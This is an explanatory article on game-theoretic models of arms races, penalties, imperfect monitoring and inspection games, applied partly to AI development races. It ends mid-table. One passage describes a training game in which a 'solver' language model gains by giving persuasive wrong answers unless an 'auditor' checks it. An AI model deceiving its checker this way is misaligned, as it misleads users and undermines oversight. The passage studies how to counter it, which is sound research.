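# Enforcement and cooperation in arms-race games under imperfect monitoring

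## What is an arms-race game, and what does enforcing restraint require?

An arms-race game is a mathematical model of two rivals, which can be states or companies. They have agreed on a limit, such as a number of warships or an amount of computing power for training AI models, and each decides whether to keep to it (restraint) or exceed it (racing) without knowing the other's decision. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, assigns each player a number for every outcome. This number is called the payoff, and it is higher for outcomes the player prefers.

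Two players with two choices each have four possible outcomes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assigns the payoffs below to two countries that might pause the development of frontier AI.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| **A races** | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

Four letters stand for a player's possible payoffs: T = 3.2 for racing alone, C = 2.5 for mutual restraint, R = 1.0 for mutual racing and S = 0.6 for restraint while the rival races. (Many textbooks use R for the "reward" of mutual cooperation. Here it is the payoff when both race.)

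Gan calculates the payoffs from a few assumptions. A country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. A country that races alone gets all the control, and otherwise the two sides split it evenly. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both values is 10 percent if nobody races, 20 percent if one side does and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and racing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so the order of the four payoffs is more reliable than their sizes.

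### Dominance and equilibrium

If B restrains, A gets 2.5 by restraining and 3.2 by racing, so racing gains 0.7. If B races, A gets 0.6 by restraining and 1.0 by racing, so racing gains 0.4. Racing is better for A whatever B does, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both restrained. This situation is called the prisoner's dilemma. The gain of 0.7 comes from exploiting a restrained rival, while the gain of 0.4 comes from protecting oneself against a racing one, and a remedy for one may not affect the other.

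An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual racing is an equilibrium because a player who switches to restraint lowers their payoff from 1.0 to 0.6. Mutual restraint is not, because a player who switches to racing raises their payoff from 2.5 to 3.2. When only one player races, the other can raise their payoff from 0.6 to 1.0 by racing too, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, uses computer-checked proofs to show that this holds in general. Whenever racing is dominant and mutual restraint is better for everyone, the game has a single equilibrium, which leaves every player worse off than mutual restraint would.

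A dominant choice must be best against anything the rival might do, while an equilibrium choice only has to be best against what the rival does in that equilibrium. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once T no longer exceeds C. For restraint to be dominant, S must also exceed R, so that a player would rather restrain alone than join a race. If only the first condition holds, a player who expects the rival to cheat has a good reason to cheat too.

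*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Racing alone yields 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and lone restraint 0. The paper then lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because a race raises the risk of catastrophe, and for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain decisive power over the loser. It concludes that racing is no longer dominant. Racing is indeed no longer strictly dominant, since both choices now yield 3 against a restrained rival, but against a racing rival, racing still yields 1 and restraint 0. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, but any doubt about the rival's restraint makes racing the better choice.

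### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

Changing one number in Gan's table is enough to produce a different game. The last column leaves out equilibria in which players choose at random.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Change to the running numbers | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | none | both race |
| Stag hunt | C > T > R > S | T falls to 2.2 | both restrain, or both race |
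| Chicken | T > C > S > R | R falls to 0.2 | one races and the other restrains |
| Deadlock | T > R > C > S | R rises to 2.8 | both race |

The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can trap a stag together, but any of them may run off after a rabbit. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go for the rabbit, because staying at the post alone brings nothing. With T at 2.2, a player does better by restraining only if the chance that the rival restrains is above 4 in 7, or about 57 percent. Enough trust can therefore sustain restraint without the penalty that the prisoner's dilemma would require.

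In chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both players, so a player who is sure that the rival will race prefers to give way. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, notes that each side therefore tries to convince the other that it will stand firm. The two sides can reach an agreement, but one can also blackmail the other.

In a deadlock, both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so there is nothing to enforce. A game can be a deadlock in each round but a dilemma over its full length. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player receives 2.4 in a round for being the only one to develop unsafely, 2.0 if both are unsafe, 1.0 if both are safe and 0.6 for being the only one to develop safely. Each round is therefore a deadlock. But unsafe choices also add to a player's own risk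 of disaster, and once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent, two players who always choose safety expect more from the whole race than two who never do.

Writers disagree about which of these games describes the race for advanced AI, mostly because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, shows how the answer depends on that judgment. In its model, winning is worth W, a catastrophe is a loss of D, and a pause is worth zero. Racing alone then beats mutual restraint only while the chance of catastrophe is below W / (W + D). If the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50 percent, and if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt. Restraint becomes dominant in this model only if catastrophe is certain, because at any lower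 chance a player facing a racing rival still does better by racing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also arrive at a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They consider a race to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring decisive military power should also expect a race for it to provoke war or end in loss of control. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for lone restraint. The gain from restraint is very large in this example, but they note that even a mild preference for restraint would be enough to make the game a stag hunt.

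Other models still treat the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times the rival's capability. With two equal rivals, this formula makes mutual racing worse than mutual restraint only if the coefficient is above 1, meaning that a country loses more security from its rival's progress than it gains from equal progress of its own. Below 1, both countries prefer mutual racing and the game is a deadlock. A prisoner's dilemma would then require the payoffs to include the danger of racing as a separate harm.

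The two players may be in different positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state leads and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states expect little harm from losing control, especially if they are close competitors, a race is the only stable outcome. When they expect more harm, the game becomes a stag hunt, and when they expect enough, both pause. Under some conditions, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

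None of this settles which game is being played, and that is often unclear. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match AI risks from a public catalogue to six standard games. The 604 risks that involved several strategic actors fitted about three games each on average, though the matching was deliberately generous, which raises that figure. Still, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson treated arms races as the product of different patterns of preferences long before anyone applied these games to AI.

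Restraint in a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, while in a stag hunt good evidence that the other side is complying may be enough. Treating a stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma can do harm, because a player who believes that the rival is bound to race will race first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises this worry about China, which it says is not obviously racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

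### The security dilemma

Jervis calls the underlying problem the security dilemma, meaning that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also threaten other countries' coasts, trade and colonies. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, Britain saw it as a threat and tended to overlook how threatening its own ships looked to Germany. This can happen even when neither side wants conquest. Jervis illustrates the problem with both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and in the stag hunt every state would be content with the status quo.

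He also found a British army memorandum from 1903 that described three of the four outcomes in a payoff table. It considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain gained an advantage. If Russia built alone, Britain was much worse off. If both built, the advantages cancelled out and the money was still spent. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would.

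Arms control begins with that missing cell. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin described its essential feature as the recognition of a common interest and of possible cooperation "even between potential enemies". Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, explains why this was a bold claim at the time. Most people accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union might share some interests, but thought the two were most opposed in military policy, which is where Schelling and Halperin saw a common interest. In the running example, that interest is worth 1.5 to each side, the difference between C and R.

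### What enforcement consists of

When T is above C, wanting mutual restraint is not enough to make it last. Enforcement is the attempt to make a violator lose more than it gains. It requires a signal, such as a satellite photograph of a new missile site, that is more likely after a violation than after compliance. It also requires a rule for which signals trigger punishment, a punishment that leaves the violator worse off, and somebody willing to carry it out. Each of these can fail separately. Gan points to a US government assessment of the START nuclear treaty that distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time.

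Penalties come from two sources. The first is an outside enforcer, such as a regulator with power over two companies, which can impose a fine or withdraw a licence. The penalty, F, is subtracted from the violator's payoff and is in the same units as T, C, R and S. Sovereign states usually have no such authority over them, and Jervis's analysis starts from there.

The other source of penalties is the rival, which can most simply respond by ending its own restraint. If A has raced alone and B answers in time by racing, A's payoff drops from 3.2 to 1.0, while B's rises from 0.6 to 1.0. B is willing to punish because R is above S. In chicken, R is below S, so B is no longer willing. Rivals can also threaten harsher penalties. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "mutually assured AI malfunction", under which states would deter one another's superintelligence projects by threatening sabotage, cyberattack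 or, as a last resort, physical attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if data centres became hard to sabotage or hack, only missiles would be left, and a state might fire them at a project it had wrongly identified.

Penalties also differ from verification. In Katzke and Futerman's account, a strong enough commitment changes a player's payoffs, whereas verification changes only what each player can safely believe about the other. Verification may be enough in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain of the rival's restraint still gains 0.7 by racing, so verification helps only if detected racing brings a penalty.

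Signals are rarely perfect. The detection probability p is the chance of an alarm in a period when a player violates, and the false-alarm probability q is the chance of an alarm in a period when everyone complies. Suppose that two countries have capped the size of their AI training runs, and that an inspectorate reads the electricity meters at their data centres every month. If one country exceeds the cap, the readings raise an alarm that month with probability p = 0.60, so the inspectorate misses the violation with probability 1 − p = 0.40. If both comply, an innocent cause such as a heatwave that drives up the demand for cooling still raises an alarm with probability q = 0.05. Monitoring is perfect when p = 1 and q = 0, and imperfect otherwise. It can also be imperfect in only one respect, as in Gan's model, where a finding may come too late but is never false.

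Enforcement also depends on who sees the alarm. Monitoring is public if the inspectorate publishes every reading, so that both countries see the same signal. Each then knows what the other has seen, and both can tell when the rule calls for punishment. Monitoring is private if each country relies on its own spies and satellites and keeps the results secret. Country A may then get a false alarm about B and start racing in response. B has complied all along and saw no alarm, so A's response looks to B like an unprovoked violation.

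## Can a penalty make restraint the best choice in a game played once?

Suppose two countries play the arms-race game once and an outside enforcer can fine them. The enforcer has a separate meter for each country and fines a country the penalty F whenever that country's meter raises an alarm. Each meter responds only to its own country's conduct, with detection probability p and false-alarm probability q. The enforcer cannot tell a true alarm from a false one, so it sometimes fines an innocent country too.

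### The conditions for restraint

Suppose that B restrains. If A restrains as well, A gets C and pays the penalty with probability q, which comes to C − qF on average. If A races, it gets T − pF on average. Restraint is better for A when

(p − q)F > T − C.

If B races, A gets S − qF from restraint and R − pF from racing, so restraint is better when

(p − q)F > R − S.

The left-hand side of both conditions is the penalty A can expect if it races, minus the penalty it can expect from false alarms if it shows restraint. The right-hand side is A's gain from racing, which is 0.7 against a restrained rival and 0.4 against a racing one.

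If the detection probability p is 0.50 and the false-alarm probability q is 0.05, then p − q is 0.45. The penalty must exceed 0.7 / 0.45 = 1.56 to stop a player from exploiting a restrained rival, and 0.4 / 0.45 = 0.89 to keep a player out of a race that the rival has started. Restraint is dominant only if both conditions hold, so the penalty must exceed 1.56. The table shows a player's average payoffs at three penalty sizes.

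| Penalty F | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 2.44 | 2.60 | 0.54 | 0.40 | Chicken |
| 2.0 | 2.40 | 2.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Restraint is dominant |

A penalty of 1.2 deters a country from racing when its rival races, but not when its rival restrains itself. The game then has two equilibria in which one country races and the other restrains itself, and a third in which both choose at random, restraining themselves 47 percent of the time. In the third, both countries race in 28 percent of cases and the average payoff is 1.43, compared with 1.0 in a race without penalties and 2.44 under mutual restraint.

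Other payoffs can reverse the order of the two thresholds. In Gan's formula, R is low because a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent. If a second racer raised it only to 25 percent, R would be 0.75 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.45, and joining a race would gain 0.85 instead of 0.4. The penalty needed to deter racing would then rise to 1.89 if the rival races and stay at 1.56 if the rival shows restraint. A penalty of 1.7 would produce a stag hunt, because racing alone would yield slightly less than mutual restraint (2.35 against 2.42) and restraint alone would yield less than mutual racing (0.52 against 0.60).

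All this assumes that the enforcer punishes every violator, but it may be willing to punish one and not two. A regulator can suspend one company's licence but may hesitate to close a whole industry, and a treaty that both sides have broken may lapse. If mutual racing goes unpunished, a player whose rival races gets 1.0 by racing and at most 0.6 by restraining. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium once the penalty F exceeds 1.56, but mutual racing remains one however large F is. Gan's model has the same feature, because its penalty is the rival's return to racing, which makes no difference to a country whose rival is already racing. Gan therefore claims only that his agreement can hold, not that the two countries will choose it.

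### How large a penalty will honest players accept?

Sovereign states can refuse to submit to an enforcer, and companies can sometimes move to a country that has none. A penalty scheme therefore has to leave compliant players better off than they would be without it. A player who always complies loses qF on average to false alarms. If the alternative to the agreement is mutual racing, the player accepts only if C − qF is greater than R, so F must stay below (C − R)/q. In the running example, this ceiling is 1.5 / 0.05 = 30.

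Any penalty between 1.56 and 30 therefore makes restraint dominant and still leaves both players better off than a race would. The range shrinks quickly as false alarms become more common. If q is 0.30, the penalty must be above 3.5 and below 5. If q is 0.35, it would have to be above 4.67 and below 4.29, which is impossible. Comparing the two limits shows that a workable penalty exists only if

p / q > (T − R) / (C − R),

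which is 2.2 / 1.5, or about 1.47, with the running payoffs. Unless an alarm is roughly one and a half times as likely after a violation as after compliance, no penalty can both deter cheating and win consent.

The cost of monitoring also comes out of the same gain of 1.5. In Gan's model, which has no false alarms, each country pays for its monitoring in advance and will pay at most 1.5. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys a system that takes 18 months on average to find a violation. If monitoring cost each country 0.5 in the example with fines, only 1.0 would remain to cover false alarms, and the highest acceptable penalty would fall from 30 to 20.

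These limits assume that a country judges the agreement by its average payoff. A penalty of 30 is more than nine times the best payoff in the game, and an honest country would face a 1 in 20 chance of incurring it. A cautious government would probably reject the agreement even if the penalty were well below the ceiling.

### Certainty and severity

The conditions for restraint model a violation as a gamble. The economist Gary Becker based a theory of crime on this idea in 1968. In that theory, as described in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a rational offender weighs the gain from misconduct against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. If there are no false alarms, deterrence depends only on the probability multiplied by the severity. A detection probability of 0.5 with a penalty of 1.4 deters as well as a detection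 probability of 0.05 with a penalty of 14, because the expected penalty is 0.7 in both cases.

Inspectors cost money, but threatening a large fine costs no more than threatening a small one. As Spengler summarises it, Becker's theory therefore favours the maximum penalty with minimum effort at detection.

False alarms change this result by an amount that depends on why detection is less likely. Inspecting one-fifth as often means catching fewer violators but also accusing fewer innocent players, whereas switching to cruder instruments reduces only the number of violators caught. The table gives the smallest penalty that deters a player whose rival shows restraint, and the average loss it causes an honest player.

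| Monitoring | p | q | Penalty needed | Honest player's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the running example | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.56 | 0.08 |
| Inspections one-fifth as frequent | 0.10 | 0.01 | 7.78 | 0.08 |
| Cruder instruments | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.70 |
| Still cruder instruments | 0.07 | 0.05 | 35 | 1.75 |

Harsher penalties can make up for rare inspections without increasing honest players' average losses, but they compensate poorly for inaccurate ones. With the crudest instruments, false alarms would lower an honest player's payoff by 1.75, which is more than the 1.5 that the agreement adds.

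Penalties also have a limit, because nobody can lose more than they have. A fine larger than a company's total assets deters no better than one that takes all of them. If the largest loss an enforcer can impose is 2, p − q must be at least 0.7 / 2 = 0.35. If it is 1, p − q must be at least 0.70. If it is below 0.7, even perfect monitoring is not enough. In Gan's payoffs, survival and full strategic control are worth a total of 5 to a country. Even taking everything from a violator that has won the race would therefore require p − q to be at least 0.14. The penalties of 7.78, 14 and 35 in the table could not be imposed, because they exceed 5.

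The penalty has to exceed the violator's gain by enough to make up for the violations that the enforcer misses. A violator that loses only its extra 0.7 when caught, and keeps it otherwise, still gains on average unless detection is certain.

The ceiling may also be lowest for the violation that matters most. A state that gains decisive military power by racing alone may be impossible to punish afterwards, so an enforcer has to impose the penalty before then. If a timely penalty cuts the violator's payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to the 1.0 of mutual racing, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make restraint the best choice when there are no false alarms. Gan finds the same figure and notes that a secret breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Such a penalty can deter a government that weighs the odds correctly, but it gives little protection against one that misjudges or ignores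 them.

### When the inspector has a choice

So far we have assumed that the enforcer has fixed values of p and q. Real inspectorates have their own budgets and interests, and may prefer not to inspect when they expect to find nothing. Inspection games treat the inspector as a player too. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces these models to studies from 1961 to 1968 of a nuclear test ban. Later work dealt with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then with agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons.

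In this example, a country would gain 0.7 by cheating while its rival shows restraint. The country decides whether to cheat and an inspector decides whether to inspect, each without knowing the other's choice. For simplicity, an inspection always reveals cheating and never produces a false alarm. Inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.1. Cheating lowers it by 1 if undetected and by 0.5 if an inspection catches it. A country caught cheating receives a penalty of 1.4.

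No pair of fixed choices is stable in this game. If the inspector always inspects, the country complies, but the inspector can then save money by not inspecting. Without inspections, the country has a reason to cheat, which gives the inspector a reason to inspect. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that both sides choose at random with particular probabilities. Each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its two options, since a player who preferred one option would always choose it.

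The country is indifferent when the expected penalty equals the gain from cheating. With a penalty of 1.4, this happens when the inspector inspects 50 percent of the time. The inspector is indifferent when the harm that an inspection can expect to prevent equals its cost. An inspection that finds a violation prevents harm of 0.5 and costs 0.1, so this happens when the country cheats 20 percent of the time. In symbols, with k for the cost of an inspection and h for the harm that a successful one prevents,

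inspection rate = (T − C) / F, and cheating rate = k / h.

If the penalty doubles to 2.8, the inspection rate falls from 50 to 25 percent, and the cheating rate stays at 20 percent. The larger penalty makes cheating less attractive at first, but inspectors then find fewer violations and cut back until cheating is as attractive as before.

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this paradox famous in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), which describes a game between the police and drivers who are tempted to speed. He proves that, in equilibrium, a larger fine reduces how often the police patrol but doesn't change how often drivers speed. In his view, Becker's theory treats the police like the weather, as if their behavior didn't depend on what drivers do, when in fact the police have less reason to patrol if drivers obey the law. Tsebelis calls this mistake the Robinson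 Crusoe fallacy, because Crusoe thought he was alone on his island until he found a footprint.

He proves that making compliance more rewarding also reduces policing and leaves the rate of violations unchanged. To reduce violations, a government has to change the inspector's payoffs. If an inspection in the example cost 0.05 instead of 0.1, cheating would fall from 20 to 10 percent. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, states the general principle that when each side tries to outsmart the other, a player's own incentives affect only what the opponent does.

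Tsebelis extends the argument to regulated industries and to economic sanctions between states. In a later article (1990), he maintains that it holds under a wide variety of conditions. He argues that it also holds when each side knows only its own payoffs, or when both gradually shift towards whichever strategy has been working better.

The paradox applies only to increases in a penalty that already exceeds the gain from cheating. A penalty of 0.5 would not deter the country in the example even if inspections were certain, so the country would always cheat. Raising the penalty to 1.4 would reduce cheating from 100 to 20 percent. Tsebelis accepts that a larger penalty may well reduce violations in the short run, before the inspectors have adjusted.

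The result also depends on the inspector gaining nothing from a larger fine. Suppose the inspector keeps half of every fine and cares only about this income and the cost of inspecting. A successful inspection then brings in 0.7 when the penalty is 1.4 and 1.4 when the penalty is 2.8, so the cheating rate falls from 14 to 7 percent. The choice of payoffs can matter in criminal justice too. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, broke Tsebelis's payoffs into their parts, rebuilt the game using findings from empirical studies, and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

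Under other assumptions, a harsher expected punishment can reduce deterrence. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that delegates monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent catches. The authority cannot simply pay for diligence, because a low count may mean either that diligent monitoring has deterred almost everyone or that lazy monitoring has missed almost everyone. Harsher punishment can reduce deterrence in this model because it lowers the highest level of monitoring that the authority can get from its agent. The result reverses if the agent cares strongly about preventing crime. An international inspectorate would face a similar difficulty in showing its funders that a year without findings was a success.

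Agarwal and colleagues find the same kind of equilibrium in the training of AI models. In their game, a "solver" may gain by giving a persuasive but wrong answer, and an "auditor" decides whether to check the solver's answer. A harsher penalty for the solver leads to fewer audits and leaves the share of honest answers unchanged. Their remedy is a separate program that keeps adjusting both models' rewards during training. With a small language model, this reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52 percent. However, a treaty inspectorate cannot change both sides' payoffs at will, as someone training two models can.

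### An inspector who commits in advance

In the penalty paradox, the inspector is free to relax when cheating becomes rarer. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector who gives up this freedom can do much better. In his version of the game, now known as inspector leadership, the inspector announces a probability of inspection and commits to it before the other side chooses. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a short proof for a game with two choices on each side.

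Suppose the inspector in the example commits to inspecting 51 percent of the time, with the penalty at 1.4. The country gets 2.5 if it complies and 3.2 − 0.51 × 1.4 = 2.486 if it cheats, so it complies. At exactly 50 percent it would be indifferent, but von Stengel shows that it must still comply in equilibrium, because otherwise the inspector could make it comply by raising the rate by any amount, however small.

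The inspector therefore inspects about as often as it did without a commitment, but cheating falls from 20 percent to zero. The inspector's average loss falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the remaining loss comes only from carrying out inspections. The country's average payoff is 2.5 with or without the commitment.

Commitment also restores much of Becker's argument, because a harsher penalty now reduces the inspections needed without allowing any cheating. If the penalty is 2.8, a committed inspection rate just above 25 percent is enough to deter cheating, and the inspector's average loss falls to 0.025.

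Tsebelis considered a police force that chooses its patrol rate by anticipating how drivers will react. He ruled out any rate above the equilibrium one because drivers would stop speeding and the police would then want to cut their patrols. This reasoning holds if the police can change the rate later. Both his analysis and Maschler's lead to the same rate of inspection, so they disagree about whether an inspector can commit to a rate in advance.

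An inspector is strongly tempted to skip the inspections it has promised, because once every country complies, each inspection costs 0.1 and finds nothing. Von Stengel describes how an inspector could commit itself by using a roulette wheel or similar device to decide, with a verifiable probability, whether an inspection takes place. A treaty could require inspectors to follow such a lottery, and if a budget were reserved for inspections, skipping them would save nothing. The inspected country cannot make a matching commitment, because it can hardly announce that it will break the treaty 20 percent of the time.

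A limited stock of inspections weakens the result. In von Stengel's main model, which extends a 1962 study by Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party can count them as they happen. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspected party gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. The inspector's best plan is then to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second.

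A country that violates in the first period then gains 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 on average. Waiting is also worth 1/3, because there is a 1 in 3 chance that the inspector uses the only inspection in the first period, and the country can then violate safely in the second. In the leadership equilibrium, the country complies in the first period and violates in the second if the inspection has been used, so commitment deters violations only while inspections remain. As a possible extension, von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections instead of their number and use a public lottery to decide when they happen. The inspected country could then never be sure that the last inspection had passed.

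Inspector leadership has become standard in the field. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) survey applications from arms control to insurance audits and environmental surveillance, and conclude that leadership applies naturally to them. They treat an inspection as a statistical test on data that the inspected party can manipulate, so it can miss violations or raise false alarms. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) apply inspector leadership to inspections that can produce false alarms. They find that under reasonable assumptions an inspected party that knows the procedures in advance will still comply.

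Errors raise the inspection rate the inspector must commit to. If an inspection caught 80 percent of violations and wrongly accused 5 percent of compliant countries, an inspector with a penalty of 1.4 would have to inspect more than 67 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

### Inspection games in the laboratory

Field studies have not settled whether harsher penalties deter crime. Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found too little evidence to confirm a deterrent effect, and he counts this as indirect support for his theory. The support is weak because, as he notes, the legal system may become stricter when crime rises, which could hide a real effect of punishment. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the penalty. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) introduced an experimental design for testing the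 paradox.

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments at the University of Leipzig with 196 participants. The participants first earned money in a quiz. A computer then made half of them inspectors and, in each of 30 periods, formed new groups of two inspectors and two potential thieves. Each thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Without inspectors, the two thieves face a prisoner's dilemma.

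Each inspector watched one potential thief. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The fine for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the periods and 25 in the other half. Rauhut and Junker began one experiment with the low fine and the other with the high one to separate the effect of the fine from the effect of practice. In equilibrium, the higher fine should have reduced inspections from 83 to 20 percent and left theft at 50 percent.

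Over 5,880 decisions, the higher fine reduced both inspections and theft. Inspections fell by less than the theory predicts. The theory rules out any fall in theft, but the statistical estimates suggest that the fine affected theft more strongly than inspection. Inspectors inspected more often than in equilibrium when the fine was high, and thieves stole less, while inspectors inspected less often than that when the fine was low, and thieves stole more.

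Rauhut and Junker compared these results with computer simulations of players who misread their opponents or make errors in their decisions. They concluded that people do both, and that punishment works because people are not perfectly strategic. If so, the result may not apply well to arms control, because a government with intelligence analysts may anticipate an inspectorate's behaviour better than a participant who is new to the game. But the participants played 30 periods and saw their opponent's choice after each one, so they had more chance to learn than most governments would. The inspectors also made a new choice in every period, so the experiments tested the paradox but not inspector leadership.

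*Bankers, beware*, by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, describes a related result from experiments on a game in which a worker chooses between high and low effort while an employer decides whether to inspect. Employers and workers together earned 19 percent more with fines for low effort than with bonuses for high effort. Bonuses did not increase effort. Employers gained from the fines, but workers earned less than they did without them.

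The inspector's own payoffs may explain this. A larger fine gives an employer who collects it more reason to inspect, so workers must shirk less often to keep the employer indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. A larger bonus gives an employer who must pay it after a good inspection less reason to inspect. For an arms agreement, this would favour funding inspections from fines over making the inspectorate pay for good behaviour, although an inspectorate funded by fines may be too ready to find violations.

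Fines do not always work better than rewards. In another experiment, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues let employers decide whether to punish or reward the worker after seeing the results of a round. Punishments and rewards reduced shirking and raised joint earnings equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection. When employers could use them whether or not they had inspected, rewards worked better, and employers who had both options mainly chose rewards.

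## Why does repetition make restraint possible, and when is the threat believed?

When no outside enforcer exists, any penalty has to come from the rival. If the game is played only once, the rival cannot punish a violation because the game is already over. Suppose instead that two countries play the same game repeatedly, and that each sees exactly what the other did before the next period begins. (The next section adds false alarms.) Each country can then make its future restraint depend on the other's past restraint.

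The simplest rule of this kind is a trigger strategy called grim trigger: restrain until somebody races, then race for ever. If B follows it, A can have C in every period, or T once and R in every period after that. A multiplies next period's payoff by the discount factor δ, the following one by δ², and so on, which makes a permanent payoff of C worth C / (1 − δ) in total. Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

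C / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δR / (1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

In the running example this is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 0.32. Cheating gains 0.7 now and loses 1.5 in every later period. At δ = 0.5, restraint is worth 5.0 in total and cheating 4.2. At δ = 0.2, restraint is worth 3.13 and cheating 3.45, so A cheats.

This condition is easy to meet. A government that values next year at 90 percent of this year would meet it even if a period lasted ten years. The condition is this weak because B sees the violation and responds one period later, but a race for advanced AI may not allow such a response.

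The punishment also does not have to last forever. If both sides race for one period after a violation and then return to restraint, δ must be at least 0.47. With two periods of racing, 0.35 is enough.

### The folk theorem and the last round

Grim trigger illustrates a more general result called the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew versions of it before anyone published a proof. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986) proved a version for players who discount the future. If two players are patient enough, they can sustain in equilibrium any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce, provided each player gets more than it could secure against a rival trying to minimize its payoff. In the running example, a player can always secure 1.0 by racing. Mutual restraint gives each player 2.5, so sufficiently patient players can sustain it.

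Sufficiently patient players could also sustain a lopsided agreement indefinitely. Suppose that A exceeds the limit in every fourth period and B tolerates this because any other departure would start a permanent race. A's payoff then averages 2.68 and B's averages 2.03, and both do better than in a race. The theorem therefore shows that restraint is possible, but it doesn't predict whether restraint will occur or how the two sides will divide the gains.

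Repetition cannot sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma if both sides know which round is the last. If a treaty expires after ten years, neither side has any future restraint to lose in the tenth year, so both race. Both can foresee this in the ninth year, and nothing they do then will change it, so they race that year too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so both race from the first.

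The argument holds only if both sides know when the game will end. If there is always some chance of another period, that chance forms part of δ. A country that weights the next period at 0.9 and thinks the game has an 80 percent chance of continuing has a δ of 0.72. Two countries that did not discount the future at all would need only a 32 percent chance of another period to sustain restraint. This favours arms treaties without an expiry date.

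### Restraint becomes an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy

The bad outcome of permanent mutual racing remains an equilibrium in the repeated game, however patient the players are. A player who expects the rival to race in every period gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by restraining, so neither player gains by restraining alone.

The table compares two plans for the whole game, grim trigger and permanent racing. Its last column shows how confident a player must be that the rival follows grim trigger before it makes sense to do the same.

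| δ | Both follow grim trigger | Race against grim trigger | Grim trigger against a racer | Both race | Confidence needed |
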